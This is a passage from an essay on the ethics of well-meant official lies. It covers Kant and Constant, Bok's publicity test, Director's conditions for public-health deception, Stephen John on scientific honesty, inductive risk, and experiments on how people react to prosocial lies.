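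De Lazari-Radek and Singer would allow far fewer lies than their examples suggest. They give five reasons for consequentialists to be open in most cases:

- A society works better when its members share a moral code and can rely on one another to follow it.
- Open discussion catches mistakes.
- Elites find it easy to justify their own privileges.
- Children have to learn morality in public, and people who never hear the real reasons for a rule don't learn to think about it.
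- Most people want others to be honest with them. Some utilitarians think a life goes worse when such a wish is frustrated, even if the person never finds out.

### Kant, Constant and the murderer

The most famous argument against all lying was a reply to the French writer Benjamin Constant. In 1797 Constant criticized "a German philosopher" for holding that it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether your friend is hiding in your house. Constant argued that every duty corresponds to someone's right, so we owe the truth only to people who have a right to it. Since nobody has a right to a truth that injures others, he concluded, you may lie to the murderer.

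An official could use this argument to defend the shortage lie in the tablet example. If healthy people learn that the tablets work, they may buy up the supply that nurses need, so the truth would injure others. The argument doesn't justify hiding the risk of torn tendons, because the truth about a side effect injures no one except, perhaps, a listener who gives up a useful medicine. The argument isn't very convincing even in a shortage, since a shopper, unlike a murderer, threatens nobody. Her taxes also pay for the agency to find out whether the tablets work, so she seems to have as good a right to the answer as anyone.

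Immanuel Kant took himself to be the "German philosopher" Constant was criticizing, and replied the same year in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives*. He thought Constant's phrase "a right to the truth" made no sense, because truth is not a possession that one person can grant to another. He argued that contracts, and all the rights based on them, depend on people being able to believe what others declare. Anyone who lies does what they can to destroy that belief, and so wrongs humanity in general, even when the lie does no wrong to the person who hears it.

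Kant adds an argument about blame. Suppose you tell the murderer that your friend isn't at home. Unknown to you, the friend has just slipped out, and the murderer meets him in the street and kills him. Kant thinks you would share responsibility for the death, because if you had told the truth, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he was searching the house.

The argument about contracts is poor, because people lie every day and contracts still bind. Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, calls it "woefully inadequate" and traces it to a 1750 pamphlet by the theologian Johann David Michaelis. He also points out that Kant's essay belongs to the philosophy of law. In his ethics of the 1790s, Kant objected instead that liars violate a duty to themselves.

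The argument that lying erodes trust is stronger against officials than against a householder who lies to a murderer. That one lie has almost no effect on whether people believe each other. But a health agency speaks to millions of people who can't check what it tells them, and it is useful largely because they believe it. Because this argument depends on consequences, it supports a strong presumption against official lies rather than Kant's complete ban.

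The murderer example is also a bad model for a press conference. Kant limits the question to cases where the speaker cannot avoid answering yes or no, and Timmermann explains that the householder cannot keep quiet because the murderer is threatening to kill him as well. An official can nearly always decline to answer, say that she doesn't know, or explain that there is a shortage. So one can believe, as most people do, that Kant was wrong about the murderer and still believe that nearly all noble lies are wrong.

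Kant's point about blame applies to officials in a weaker form. He goes too far only in holding that people who tell the truth are never at fault for what follows. If the agency falsely announces that the tablets are useless, and a man who would have bought one dies of the fever, the agency has contributed to his death by deceiving him. It has not done so if it tells the truth and he finds the shelves empty.

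### Government by people who know better

The philosopher Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House" utilitarianism, after the residences of British colonial governors. De Lazari-Radek and Singer explain the charge by describing white administrators who can discuss how best to rule the natives only with one another and the imperial government. The administrators will therefore tend to persuade themselves that whatever suits the empire is best for everyone.

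Even consequentialists have reason to worry about noble lies. A noble lie does good only if the liars judge correctly what is good for the people they deceive. Liars can't consult those people without revealing the lie, so they consult colleagues, who usually share their interests and assumptions. Their judgement is then likely to be poor, and nobody is in a position to correct it. For example, when doctors hid cancer diagnoses, a patient who believed he had an ulcer could hardly tell them that he would rather know the truth.

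De Lazari-Radek and Singer treat this as a practical danger and count it among their reasons for openness, but they deny that it makes every secret policy wrong. Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, tries to turn it into an objection of principle. Any moral theory implies that certain people should bear certain burdens. He argues that whether a burden is acceptable must be judged largely from the point of view of the person who bears it. If she isn't allowed to know the theory, nobody can justify her burden to her, so the theory as a whole remains unjustified.

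Cholbi writes about secret moral theories rather than single lies, but his argument also applies to the violinist who takes the tablet because the agency hid the risk to her tendons. The agency has decided that a lower risk of fever is worth a higher risk to her career without asking her, though only she knows what her career means to her. People are often wrong about their own interests, as a consequentialist could point out, but the agency knows far less about her than she does.

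### Consent and Bok's publicity test

Another objection applies only to governments. A democratic government has authority because the people consent to it. They can't really consent to something the government has lied to them about. So a government that lies to its people undermines its own authority.

This argument is most convincing when a government lies about its own activities. In 2013 James Clapper, then the US director of national intelligence, told Congress that the National Security Agency did not knowingly collect data on millions of Americans. It did, and voters could hardly object to a programme they didn't know existed. The argument is weaker against a lie about whether a medicine works, though voters who believe that lie can't judge how well the government handled the shortage. It also allows for kinds of deception that people could agree to in advance. Most drivers, for instance,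 accept that the police use unmarked cars.

Sissela Bok developed the best-known version of this idea in her book *Lying* (1978). Under her publicity test, a lie is acceptable only if the liar could defend it openly to reasonable people, including the people it would deceive. Liars should first look for an honest alternative. Bok thought they needed such a test because they give themselves credit for good intentions, overlook the harm and forget what it is like to be deceived. In a passage that Stokke quotes, she writes that people who discover an important lie realise it left them "unable to make choices for themselves".

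Suppose a health agency had to defend the rule "We will hide side effects when we think people would otherwise refuse a useful drug." Anyone who expects to take a drug one day has reason to reject that rule. The rule "We will say that a scarce medicine is useless, so that nurses can have it" would be easier to defend, since anyone might need a nurse, but it would also fail unless the agency had a good answer to why it couldn't ration the medicine instead.

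The test's weakness is that the reasonable people are usually imaginary, and an official convinced her lie is necessary will imagine them agreeing with her. That is a good reason to prefer real debate in advance, and Bok wanted governments to get the public's consent before using deception.

Brad Hooker, in *Publicity in morality* (2010), defends a more general requirement that moral rules be suitable for everyone to know, teach to children and use to justify themselves to others. He traces this requirement back through John Rawls and Kurt Baier to Kant. De Lazari-Radek and Singer had objected that philosophers who build publicity into the meaning of "morality", as Rawls and Bernard Gert do, settle by definition whether a secret act can be right. That objection seems fair, because whether the general should have spared the deserter is a real question that a definition can't answer.

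They also replied to the version in Hooker's earlier book, which allows people to break ordinary rules to prevent a disaster. In their example, an army's soldiers are too foolish to judge when a position is lost, so their country's survival depends on everyone obeying the rule "stay at your post". One brilliant soldier sees correctly that resistance is hopeless and runs away. If he explains his reasons on television, the others will start running whenever they feel frightened, and the country will fall. He has to lie about why he left to prevent that disaster. So anyone who makes an exception for disasters may also have to allow secrecy and lies in them. The example is far-fetched, but the reasoning is good. Because it applies only to disasters, it doesn't weaken the case for publicity in most of what health officials do.

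### Director's four conditions

In *Public Health Officials Should Almost Always Tell the Truth*, Samuel Director, a philosopher at Florida Atlantic University, tries to say exactly when a government may lie. He starts with lies between friends. If a friend cooks you a bad dinner and asks whether you liked it, Director thinks you may say yes only if the truth would really hurt your friend, the lie would do more good than harm, you are confident it would work, and you couldn't do as well by changing the subject.

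He then raises the standard for governments, because they have far more power over citizens than friends have over each other, and know much less about what any one citizen wants. On his account, a government may lie to the public only if it has good reason to be highly confident that:

1. people are facing a very serious harm;
2. lying would do enough good to be worthwhile once its costs are subtracted;
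3. telling the lie would prevent that harm;
4. no honest and morally acceptable method would work nearly as well.

He presents these as necessary conditions, so a lie could meet all four and still be wrong. He thinks some lies about legitimate covert operations would meet them, because a terrorist cell that hears about a raid in advance will escape it. He thinks Clapper's answer to Congress met none of them.

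Director thinks health officials can usually tell whether a threat is serious but have much more trouble showing that a lie would do more good than harm. In 2021 officials in Colorado falsely announced that a flash flood had closed a highway because they wanted less traffic on it. A driver who hears about this may ignore the next flood warning. Lies also set precedents for people with worse motives. If officials may lie to protect health, others can stretch that principle to justify lies that protect war morale, like those officials told during the influenza of 1918. And in a country with many health authorities, a lie may not work unless they all tell it.

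The mask case has to be hypothetical, since there is no good evidence that Fauci believed his March 2020 advice was false. Suppose officials did think masks would help the public but denied it to save them for hospitals. The harm they wanted to prevent was certainly great enough, but to justify the lie they also needed good reason to believe that honest advice would empty the shops of masks, that this would leave hospitals short, that the lie would prevent it, and that the later damage from lying would be smaller than the benefit. Director points out that epidemiologists aren't experts on most of these questions. He would also want economists, policy specialists and moral philosophers involved, and thinks even they could offer only a "semi-educated guess".

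He gives the example of the World Health Organization, which warned early in the pandemic that masks might give people a false sense of security and lead them to neglect things like washing their hands. People have made the same argument against bicycle helmets and the HPV vaccine. But in a *British Medical Journal* article he cites, Mantzari and colleagues looked at the latest systematic reviews for four such measures and found no evidence that people offset the protection by taking more risks.

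The hardest requirement for the lie to meet would be that it is substantially better than honest methods. Director suggests that the government could have restricted mask sales to medical buyers until the shortage ended, ordered more production, and advised everyone else to make cloth masks. Restricting sales is coercive, but he prefers a brief, open restriction to a lie, provided the restriction serves only public health, does more good than harm, ends with the crisis, and has no equally good voluntary substitute.

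He is too optimistic in expecting that honest advice would have raised demand enough for manufacturers to solve the shortage quickly. Factories can't double their output of medical masks in a week or two, and news of a coming sales ban might have started a rush to the shops. But a defender of the lie has to show that it worked much better than honesty would have, which is also doubtful. Adams tweeted in February both that masks did not work for the public and that health workers badly needed them, so an attentive reader could easily have concluded that masks were worth having. An honest appeal to leave masks for nurses, combined with a limit on sales, might have done at least as well.

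### Permission in advance, and disasters

The political theorist Dennis Thompson would add a requirement of second-order honesty. A government may sometimes deceive people, but it must disclose that it does so and what rules it follows. Combined with Bok's demand for prior consent, this means officials may deceive the public only under rules the public has seen and approved.

Director has some sympathy for requiring the public's consent to such lies but rejects the requirement for three reasons. Some citizens would never consent, so requiring unanimous consent would rule out every lie. A majority vote would be easier to win, but a government that had lost the public's trust would lose the vote, and so could not tell a lie that would save people in a dire emergency. Finally, we don't ask friends for permission before we lie to spare their feelings.

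Director's point about distrusted governments is weaker than it looks, because people who don't trust a government are unlikely to believe what it tells them, so its lie probably wouldn't save them. His comparison with friends is also surprising, since he argues that governments should meet a higher standard than friends do.

A better objection to second-order honesty is that openly adopting rules that permit lying will often make the lies fail. Suppose the agency announces in advance that it may call a medicine useless during a shortage. When it does so in the next shortage, people will guess that the medicine works and rush to buy it. Open rules about secrecy can still work well. Drivers, for example, can know that unmarked police cars exist without knowing which cars they are.

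In a footnote, Director mentions another possibility, a law requiring officials to tell the public about a lie once the emergency is over. This wouldn't expose any particular lie until it had served its purpose, though people would learn to be suspicious during emergencies. Officials would also have to assume that the public will find out.

He concedes that officials need less confidence that a lie will work when the potential harm is catastrophic. He thinks they should not tell a lie that has a 10% chance of preventing a mild harm, but he is inclined to think they may tell one that has the same chance of preventing human extinction. Thomas Hill, whom Stokke discusses, similarly thinks a person's right to make her own decisions can be overridden when that is necessary to avert "a major disaster".

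It is hard to deny that some disasters would be bad enough to justify a lie. But the exception is easy to abuse, because an official who wants to lie has an incentive to call the situation catastrophic, and may sincerely believe it is. De Lazari-Radek and Singer make a related point about Hooker, who counts a single death as a disaster in some cases. If one death is enough, almost any government health lie could qualify. Director's concession also applies only to confidence that the lie will work, so officials facing a catastrophe would still have to show that honesty wouldn't do nearly as well.

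### A calculation with invented numbers

A consequentialist has to compare the lives a lie saves with the deaths it causes later. The numbers in this example are invented. In the tablet shortage, the agency could announce that tablets do nothing for healthy people. If the lie works, nurses get the tablets and *B* = 500 people survive who would otherwise have died. The chance that it works is *p* = 0.4. The chance that the public finds out is *e* = 0.7, and if that happens, *L* people will die later because they ignore sound advice.

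The lie can be expected to save *pB* = 0.4 × 500 = 200 lives and lose *eL* = 0.7*L*. These are equal when *L* is about 286, so the lie does more harm than good if exposure would cause more deaths than that.

But the lie must save more lives than any honest action the agency could take, not just more than silence. Suppose that restricting sales to hospitals would save 120 lives. The lie is then better only if 200 − 0.7*L* is more than 120, so *L* must be below about 114, which is less than half the limit when the only alternative is silence.

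| Chance of exposure | *L* at which the lie breaks even | *L* at which the honest policy does as well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2,000 | 800 |
| 0.7 | 286 | 114 |
| 1 | 200 | 80 |

Sidgwick had in mind cases like a 0.1 chance of exposure, where secrecy makes the lie look worthwhile. Officials would face a chance of 1 under a law that made them confess afterwards. The result also depends on whether the lie works. If *p* is 0.3 instead of 0.4 and the chance of exposure is 0.7, the lie does better than the honest policy only if *L* is below about 43. If *p* is 0.24 or less, the lie can't do better even if exposure does no harm.

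Director would reject this lie without needing to know *L*. A 40% chance of success is far below high confidence, and 500 deaths, though terrible, are probably not the kind of catastrophe for which he would lower his standard. A strict consequentialist would have to estimate *L* before deciding.

Officials can rarely do that. The deaths would come years later, perhaps in a different kind of emergency handled by a different agency. Their number depends on how dangerous that emergency turns out to be, which nobody can know when telling the lie. If 10,000 people ignore the next warning and the danger kills 1 in 1,000 of them, *L* is 10, and the lie still saves many lives overall. If it kills 1 in 20, *L* is 500, and the lie leads to many more deaths than it prevents.

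Officials can't learn much from past noble lies either. Someone who refuses a vaccine may have several reasons, and an old lie about tablets may be only one of them. Lies that stayed secret aren't available to study. Officials also can't ask the public how it would react without giving the lie away, so the people who already want to tell the lie have to guess.

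## Do scientists owe the public sincerity and openness?

Most philosophers who write about official lies start from a presumption of honesty and ask what could outweigh it. Stephen John questions this presumption in *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication* (2018), arguing that scientists have no basic obligation to be sincere, honest, open or transparent. He accepts that honesty should be the default, but he thinks scientists should be honest when it helps people form beliefs that the evidence supports, not because they owe anyone honesty for its own sake.

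### How people learn from experts

John's main example is climate science. Someone who wonders whether human activity is warming the planet can't run a climate model, but she hears that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews the research, has reached a conclusion, and she believes it. Figdor (2023) explains in *Science Journalism and Epistemic Virtues in Science Communication* that John thinks believing the IPCC in this way involves two assumptions. The "sociological premise" is that scientific institutions work well enough that the best explanation for their asserting a claim is that it meets scientific standards of evidence. The "epistemological premise" is that if a claim meets those standards, she should accept it too.

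People can reject one assumption and accept the other. An astrologer may follow the rules of astrology, but most people won't believe the horoscope because they don't accept those rules. Climate sceptics usually accept scientific standards but suspect that politics or money explains what climate scientists say.

If John is right, listeners depend on institutions such as peer review to stop scientists from asserting things too early, not on any scientist's personal word. Suppose a member of the panel privately doubts one of its findings but presents it at a press conference anyway. She says something she doesn't believe, but her listeners learn what the evidence supports. If she instead announced a hunch from unreviewed data, she would be sincere but might mislead them.

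John is right that scientists don't owe the public their private opinions, but this doesn't show that they may deceive. The speaker at the press conference doesn't deceive her audience, because they take her to be reporting the panel's finding, and she is. Figdor, a philosopher and former news journalist, points out that reporters write "The IPCC said" for much the same reason. A spokesperson who doubts a finding can also attribute it to the panel this way.

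### When the truth misleads

John's argument against openness starts from the claim that the public has a false "folk philosophy of science". For example, people may think that good scientists always welcome debate, but it can be useful for a few scientists to defend a new theory stubbornly until there is enough evidence to test it. People who misunderstand how science works may therefore mistake good scientific practice for bad when they see it.

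For example, a patient who thinks good doctors know everything by heart might lose faith in his physician if he saw her look up a drug in a database, although looking it up makes the prescription safer. If she hides her reliance on databases, he continues to trust her, and his trust is justified.

The argument draws on a real case, "Climategate". In November 2009, shortly before a climate summit, someone published emails taken from the Climatic Research Unit at the University of East Anglia. Moore (2018) quotes several in *Transparency and the Dynamics of Trust and Distrust*. In one, Phil Jones, the unit's director, promised to keep two papers out of the next IPCC report "even if we have to redefine what the peer-review literature is". In another, he described a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in temperatures estimated from tree rings, which stopped matching thermometer readings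 after about 1960, and the trick was to add the thermometer readings to the graph.

Moore says the emails showed nothing like fraud, but many people thought they did. These people had rejected the sociological premise, and some also rejected well-supported climate findings.

*Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* (2024), a paper in *Science and Engineering Ethics*, draws the opposite lesson, that the scientists had not been open and that sceptics did so much damage with the emails partly because nobody had publicly explained how the researchers weighed their evidence. This is at least half right. One email mentioned a way around freedom of information requests, and an inquiry led by Muir Russell in 2010 found the scientists honest but criticized their lack of openness. But a careful public explanation of tree rings would not have stopped hostile readers from quoting "hide the decline".

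John's argument against honesty is more radical. By honesty he means admitting uncertainty, and he worries that politicians who hear a vague forecast will delay acting on it. In his example, as Figdor describes it, a shepherd sees one wolf but shouts that a pack is attacking, because that will bring the townsfolk running. They come to believe, correctly, that the sheep are in danger. John calls this "well-leading", the benevolent counterpart of misleading, and thinks a falsely precise climate forecast could work the same way.

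People act on the false part of a noble lie as well as the true part. Suppose scientists expect the sea to rise by 30 to 90 centimetres but announce 60, because a single number sounds more convincing. Voters correctly learn that the sea is rising. But a town that builds its wall for 60 centimetres, because nobody told its engineers to allow for more, will flood if the sea rises by 80.

### Wishful speaking

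John proposes that scientists should never engage in "wishful speaking", even when they think it would do good. He defines it as "communicating ill-established claims for non-epistemic ends". Non-epistemic ends, such as conserving masks or winning an election, are any aims other than giving people well-founded beliefs.

Wishful thinking is believing something because one would like it to be true. John argues in *Science, truth and dictatorship* (2019) that "wishful speaking" better describes cases like that of Trofim Lysenko, the Soviet agronomist who rejected genetics and had Stalin's support. A biologist who praised Lysenko to keep his job might not have believed any of it, so his fault would lie in what he told other people.

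This rule forbids many of the lies that John's title might seem to permit. John would have to condemn, for instance, a lie about masks told to save them for hospitals. He allows a false statement that gets a well-supported claim across. He might excuse an official who gave an exact herd immunity threshold because people ignore ranges, provided she only meant to convey that most of the population needed to be immune. If she chose the number to get more people vaccinated, she would be speaking wishfully.

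It is hard to see how anyone could tell those two officials apart, or how either could be sure which one she was. Figdor makes a related objection to John's claim that wishful speaking is wrong because it treats people's beliefs as mere means to be manipulated. She says that well-leading does the same. He could answer that it doesn't, because it gives people beliefs that are in their own interest to hold. But the shepherd wants to save the sheep, and cares what the townsfolk believe only because they won't come otherwise. Similarly, climate scientists who exaggerate their precision to get a policy passed care what people believe only because the policy won't pass otherwise.

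### Experts who don't trust the public

Moore finds John's argument disquietingly persuasive and compares it to the way doctors once hid cancer diagnoses. He thinks experts' distrust of the public matters at least as much as the public's distrust of experts, which people often complain about. He quotes the economist Dani Rodrik, who says economists argue in seminars about the harms of trade agreements but leave out the caveats in public so they don't "provide ammunition to the barbarians".

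Moore also makes the practical objection that well-leading can't work if scientists tell people they are doing it, and that it only works on people who already trust them. But climate scientists most need to persuade people who are suspicious and looking for signs of deceit. John admits that the strategy can backfire if people discover what the experts left out, but he doesn't explain what to do about an audience that starts out distrustful.

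Figdor thinks he misses this problem because his account of how people learn from experts leaves out a step, which she calls the "priority premise". Listeners must also rank scientific institutions above the others that compete for their belief, including churches, companies and television channels. A person might think the IPCC does good science and still prefer to believe someone else. In the mid-twentieth century scientists could usually take the public's deference for granted, but now they have to earn it, and Figdor thinks openness is one way to do so because it treats people with respect. She compares scientists to journalists, who never enjoyed such deference. *The New York Times* now explains how it gathers its climate reporting and why it sometimes doesn't identify a source. This shows what the newspaper's editors think will win trust, but she gives no figures to show that it does.

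John's best reply is that outsiders can make experts worse by watching them too closely. Moore takes this seriously and cites the economist Andrea Prat, who argued in 2005 that investors can do better by judging fund managers on their returns than by making them explain their strategy, because managers who must explain themselves will choose whatever sounds sensible to an outsider. But the public can't judge forecasts of sea levels in 2100 by their results, which won't be known for decades.

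Moore replies that people seldom judge experts without help. They rely on "trust proxies", such as a newspaper, a parliamentary committee or a campaign group, that have the time to look closely. During the AIDS epidemic, many patients relied on the activist group ACT UP, whose members learned enough about clinical trials to challenge how researchers ran them. The activists accepted medical science but wanted better trials. Moore thinks such distrust can make institutions more trustworthy, because it leads to scrutiny and then to safeguards. As John could point out, proxies may share the public's false ideas about science, and some will be dishonest. But even good proxies can't do their job if scientists mislead them too.

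### Obligations that come with trust

In *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities* (2020), Joshua Kelsall calls John an epistemic paternalist and argues that expert authorities have strong obligations to be open, honest and transparent because they hold positions of public trust. Similarly, members of a club trust its treasurer with their money, and in return she owes them true accounts, even if the accounts will worry them.

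John could say that the members mainly want their money to be safe, just as the public mainly wants to end up with well-founded beliefs. But a treasurer who falsified the accounts to prevent a panic would still have wronged the members, even if she had invested their money wisely, because they never asked her to manage what they thought of her. The comparison works less well for openness, since treasurers don't have to publish their emails.

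*Epistemic Trust in Scientific Experts* bases the obligation on what experts do, whether or not they hold office. A scientist who works in a laboratory and never addresses the public hasn't asked for its trust. A doctor who goes on television to say that masks work has invited viewers to rely on her, and she knows that they can't easily check what she says. They expect her to be careful with them because she knows this. The paper's evidence for this expectation is that people resent an expert who misleads them but not a faulty thermometer. The paper allows for exceptions, such as keeping quiet about how to build an atomic bomb, and accepts that the relationship is weaker between a broadcaster and an audience than between a doctor and a patient.

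This argument depends on how people would react. John could reply that the townsfolk might thank the shepherd once they saw their sheep alive. If so, they resent only falsehoods that show incompetence or ill will.

Almassi (2025) discusses a test from the philosopher Annette Baier in *Glass Hospitals*. Baier thought that a trust relationship is morally bad if either party relies on something about the other that would weaken if the other knew of this reliance. Friends who plan a surprise party pass, because the guest of honour will trust them just as much afterwards. A scientist who gives falsely precise forecasts fails if she relies on listeners taking her numbers at face value, because they would stop if they knew what she was doing. The physician who consults databases also seems to fail if her patient's faith depends on not knowing about them. But she could explain why looking things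 up is safer, and most patients would probably accept that.

Almassi agrees with much of what John says about transparency, though he doesn't think experts should lie. He argues that people need experts to interpret information as well as release it. For example, a doctor who recommends vaccination has to decide whether to mention that Andrew Wakefield, whose discredited research linked a vaccine to autism, still disagrees. Raising it with some parents would waste the appointment or make the claim look respectable, but ignoring it would be a mistake with parents who believe Wakefield. A general rule of disclosure can't settle the matter, because the right choice depends on which parents the doctor is talking to.

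John's case against total openness is much better than his case against honesty. A scientist can decline to publish her emails, or leave out a discredited objection, without giving anyone a false belief, but she deceives people if she invents a precise number.

### How much evidence is enough?

John's rule against wishful speaking also requires scientists to decide when a claim is well established, and they can't do that from the evidence alone. In 1953 the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that how sure we need to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. *Inconvenient Truth and Inductive Risk in Covid-19 Science* (Lichtenstein, 2022) repeats his example. A drug company that says its drug has no lethal side effects needs stronger evidence than a belt company that says its buckles won't break, because a mistake about the drug would be worse. Philosophers call the risk of such a mistake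 inductive risk.

Let *q* be the probability that a claim is true, *F* the harm done by asserting it if it is false, and *S* the harm done by staying silent if it is true. Asserting the claim has an expected harm of (1 − *q*)*F* and staying silent has an expected harm of *qS*, so asserting it is better when *q* is greater than *F*/(*F* + *S*). If a false assertion would be nine times as bad as a mistaken silence, scientists should be at least 90% sure before they speak. If the two mistakes are equally bad, they need only be more than 50% sure.

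But *F* and *S* aren't the same for everyone. Suppose a health agency is 95% sure that a new tablet doesn't damage tendons. That may be enough for a retired accountant who fears the fever it prevents, but a violinist might want to be 99% sure. The agency can sincerely announce that the tablet is safe for tendons and still have made a choice she would reject. John (2019), in *Epistemic risk paternalism*, calls it "epistemic risk misalignment" when scientists settle such questions by values their audience doesn't share.

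One solution is for scientists to be open about those values. Intemann (2024), in *Value transparency and promoting warranted trust in science communication*, defends a moderate version, in which scientists should disclose value judgements that could foreseeably change what people believe or do. An agency that reports on a toxic chemical should say that it might be wrong, and whether it worried more about harm to people's health or about regulating too much. It needn't describe every statistical choice, just as a doctor needn't tell a patient everything about a disease.

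The folk philosophy of science that John describes is a problem for this proposal too. Many people think that values play no part in good scientists' research, so they may take an honest disclosure of values as a confession of bias. Intemann replies that such people would be withdrawing their trust for a bad reason, and that hiding the values would only reinforce their mistake. Hiding them may also fail. During the pandemic, many people noticed that advice on isolation put public health ahead of income, schooling and liberty, whether or not officials said so. The few experiments she cites conflict. In one, scientists who disclosed their values lost credibility mainly with people who didn't share those values, but in another, disclosure didn't reduce scientists' credibility even with such people.

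John can still object that teaching the public how science works could take decades, and that meanwhile someone who stops believing climate scientists for a bad reason will vote the same way as someone with a good one. Intemann accepts that openness may reduce trust in the short term. Her view is more plausible where opponents are looking hard for hidden motives, as in climate politics, because scientists there can't expect to hide their values for long.

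### When a claim is convenient

Inductive risk can also seem to justify a noble lie. Lichtenstein calls a claim convenient if experts accepting it would do some good, whether or not it is true. In early 2020, "masks don't protect the general public" was convenient because people who believed it would leave masks for hospitals. Other claims are inconvenient because accepting them could do harm, even if they are true. Some scientists may have dismissed the idea that the COVID-19 virus leaked from a laboratory partly because they feared it would encourage xenophobia.

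If officials count a claim's convenience when deciding whether to announce it, they may announce claims they think are probably false. Suppose that saying masks don't protect shoppers would do 90 units of harm if it is false (*F*), and that staying silent would do 10 if it is true (*S*), because people would waste money and neglect better precautions. Officials should then be 90% sure before they say it. Now suppose that saying it would also do 50 units of good (*K*), whether or not it is true, by saving masks for nurses, who are far more exposed than shoppers. The required probability falls to (*F* − *K*)/(*F* + *S*), or 40%, so officials would announce the claim even if they thought it had only a 45% chance of being true. If the benefit were 90 units, they would announce it whatever the evidence showed.

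Lichtenstein concludes that setting the standard of evidence by convenience amounts to permitting noble lies. In his view, the standard should depend only on the harm of being wrong. If masks don't protect shoppers, advising shoppers to wear them does harm by wasting masks. But the advice could leave hospitals short of masks even if it is correct, so a shortage is no reason to demand better evidence that masks work.

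Officials could have misled people about masks in this way without planning to deceive anyone. On 8 March 2020 the Surgeon General, Jerome Adams, said in a television interview that masks "do not work for the general public". When an interviewer asked him that July whether shortages were the reason he had said this, he mentioned the science at the time but said that hoarding was "part of it". He may have believed his statement but accepted it on weaker evidence than he would have demanded for an inconvenient one. Lichtenstein also suspects that Fauci did something like this, but he can't show what standard of evidence either man used.

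A consequentialist will object that nurses' lives matter just as much whether or not they die because a scientific claim was wrong. Lichtenstein doesn't deny that their lives matter. He thinks a society could let scientists bend their standards for good causes, as other people do, but would then have less reason to give them political power. He rejects giving experts great power because of their scientific authority while also letting them adjust their standards of evidence to suit their aims. Officials can keep their standards fixed and still take the nurses into account, by openly asking the public to leave masks for them.

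## How do people react to well-meant lies in experiments?

Several psychologists have studied reactions to well-meant lies by letting people discover that a stranger lied for someone's benefit, usually in a game played for a dollar or two. People in these games often come to like a kind liar, but they are less willing to believe the liar afterwards. They react much worse if the liar had to guess what would be good for them.

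### Kind liars and unkind truths

The best-known experiments, reported in *Prosocial lies* (Levine and Schweitzer, 2015), use a coin flip. A player called the Sender learns that the coin landed on heads and tells another player, the Receiver, either "heads" or "tails". The Receiver, who knows nothing else, then picks a side, and that choice decides what both players earn. If the Receiver picks correctly, the Sender gets $2 and the Receiver gets nothing. If the Receiver picks wrongly, the Sender gets $1.75 and the Receiver gets $1. A Sender who lies therefore gives up 25 cents to earn a stranger a dollar.

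In the first experiment, 121 people were Receivers. Some received a true message and some a false one, and then the researchers revealed everything the Sender had known. Each Receiver then played a trust game with the same Sender. They got $1 and could keep it or pass it to the Sender. If they passed it, it grew to $3, and the Sender could keep it all or return $1.50. Passing the dollar means relying on the Sender's goodwill, so the game measures benevolence-based trust. Of the people whose Sender had lied to help them, 56% passed the dollar, compared with 32% of those whose Sender had told the truth.

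When 257 other people only learned how a Sender had treated someone else, 39% trusted the liar and 21% trusted the truth-teller, so gratitude alone doesn't explain the trust in liars. In a third experiment, people also trusted Senders whose lies earned both players more money, even though lying cost these Senders nothing.

Honesty and selfishness went together in these games, because every honest Sender had told a truth that left their partner with nothing. The paper's subtitle, "When deception breeds trust", could therefore mislead readers into thinking that lying itself builds trust. In a later experiment with 974 people, Levine and Schweitzer separated lying from selfishness by swapping the payoffs for half the participants, so that telling the truth became the generous choice.

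| What participants knew about the Sender | Share who passed their money |
|---|---|
| Lied, which helped the partner | 71% |
| Told the truth, which helped the partner | 66% |
| Nothing about the Sender's choice | 44% and 49%, in two groups |
| Told the truth, which hurt the partner | 28% |
| Lied, which hurt the partner | 22% |

Generosity raised trust by more than 40 percentage points, and lying made little difference. This is partly encouraging for anyone considering a noble lie, since people seem able to forgive a lie when they can see it was kind. But a Sender who could help just as much by telling the truth gained almost nothing by lying.

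### Liking someone and believing them

You can pass someone a dollar without believing what they say, so Levine and Schweitzer invented another game, called Rely-or-Verify, to measure integrity-based trust. The Red player knows whether the amount of money in a jar is odd or even, and sends the Blue player a message about it. Blue earns $1.50 for reporting the right answer, and can either rely on Red's message or pay 50 cents to find out the truth. Red earns most by telling a lie that Blue believes.

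| | Blue relies on the message | Blue pays to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| Red told the truth | Blue $1.50, Red $0.75 | Blue $1.00, Red $0.50 |
| Red lied | Blue $0, Red $1.50 | Blue $1.00, Red $0 |

If *p* is the probability that Red's message is true, Blue earns 1.5*p* dollars on average by relying on it and $1 for certain by verifying it. Blue therefore does better on average by relying on the message only if *p* is more than two-thirds.

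In the last experiment, 457 people each learned how one of two Senders had behaved in four rounds of the coin game with four different partners. One Sender had lied every time, always to the partner's benefit. The other had told the truth every time, always at the partner's expense and twice at their own. Participants then played either the trust game or Rely-or-Verify with that Sender. In the trust game, 57% passed money to the kind liar and 40% to the truth-teller. In Rely-or-Verify the result reversed, with 37% relying on the liar and 57% on the truth-teller.

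People still relied on the kind liar about as much as on a stranger. In a pilot study, 31% relied on a Red player they knew nothing about, which is not clearly different from the 37% who relied on the liar. The comparison is rough because the pilot took place in a laboratory and the main experiment online, but it suggests that the honest Sender had built up a reputation for accuracy that the kind liar had not.

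A person listening to health advice is in much the same position as Blue. She has to decide whether to take the agency's word or take the trouble to check it, which she may not be able to do. The trust game is more like deciding whether to give the agency a bigger budget. If people respond to institutions as they did to these Senders, a health agency whose noble lie was discovered could remain well liked but struggle to get people to follow its advice.

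### When the liar has to guess

Everyone in the coin game agrees that a dollar is better than nothing, but officials can rarely be so sure what people want. *A Theoretical and Empirical Investigation of Prosocial Lying* (Lupoli, 2018) includes a chapter, written with Emma Levine and Adam Greenberg, on lies whose benefit is open to dispute. The chapter reports seven studies with 2,260 people.

They changed the coin game so that the Sender's message affected only the Receiver's prize. In one study of 534 people, some Receivers learned that the Sender had to lie to get them two lottery tickets instead of one, an indisputable benefit. For others, the choice was between a ticket for a chance at $10 that day and one for a chance at $30 in three months. People in a pretest had valued these two tickets about equally, so a Sender who lied to get someone one of them had to guess which they would prefer,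 which made the lie paternalistic.

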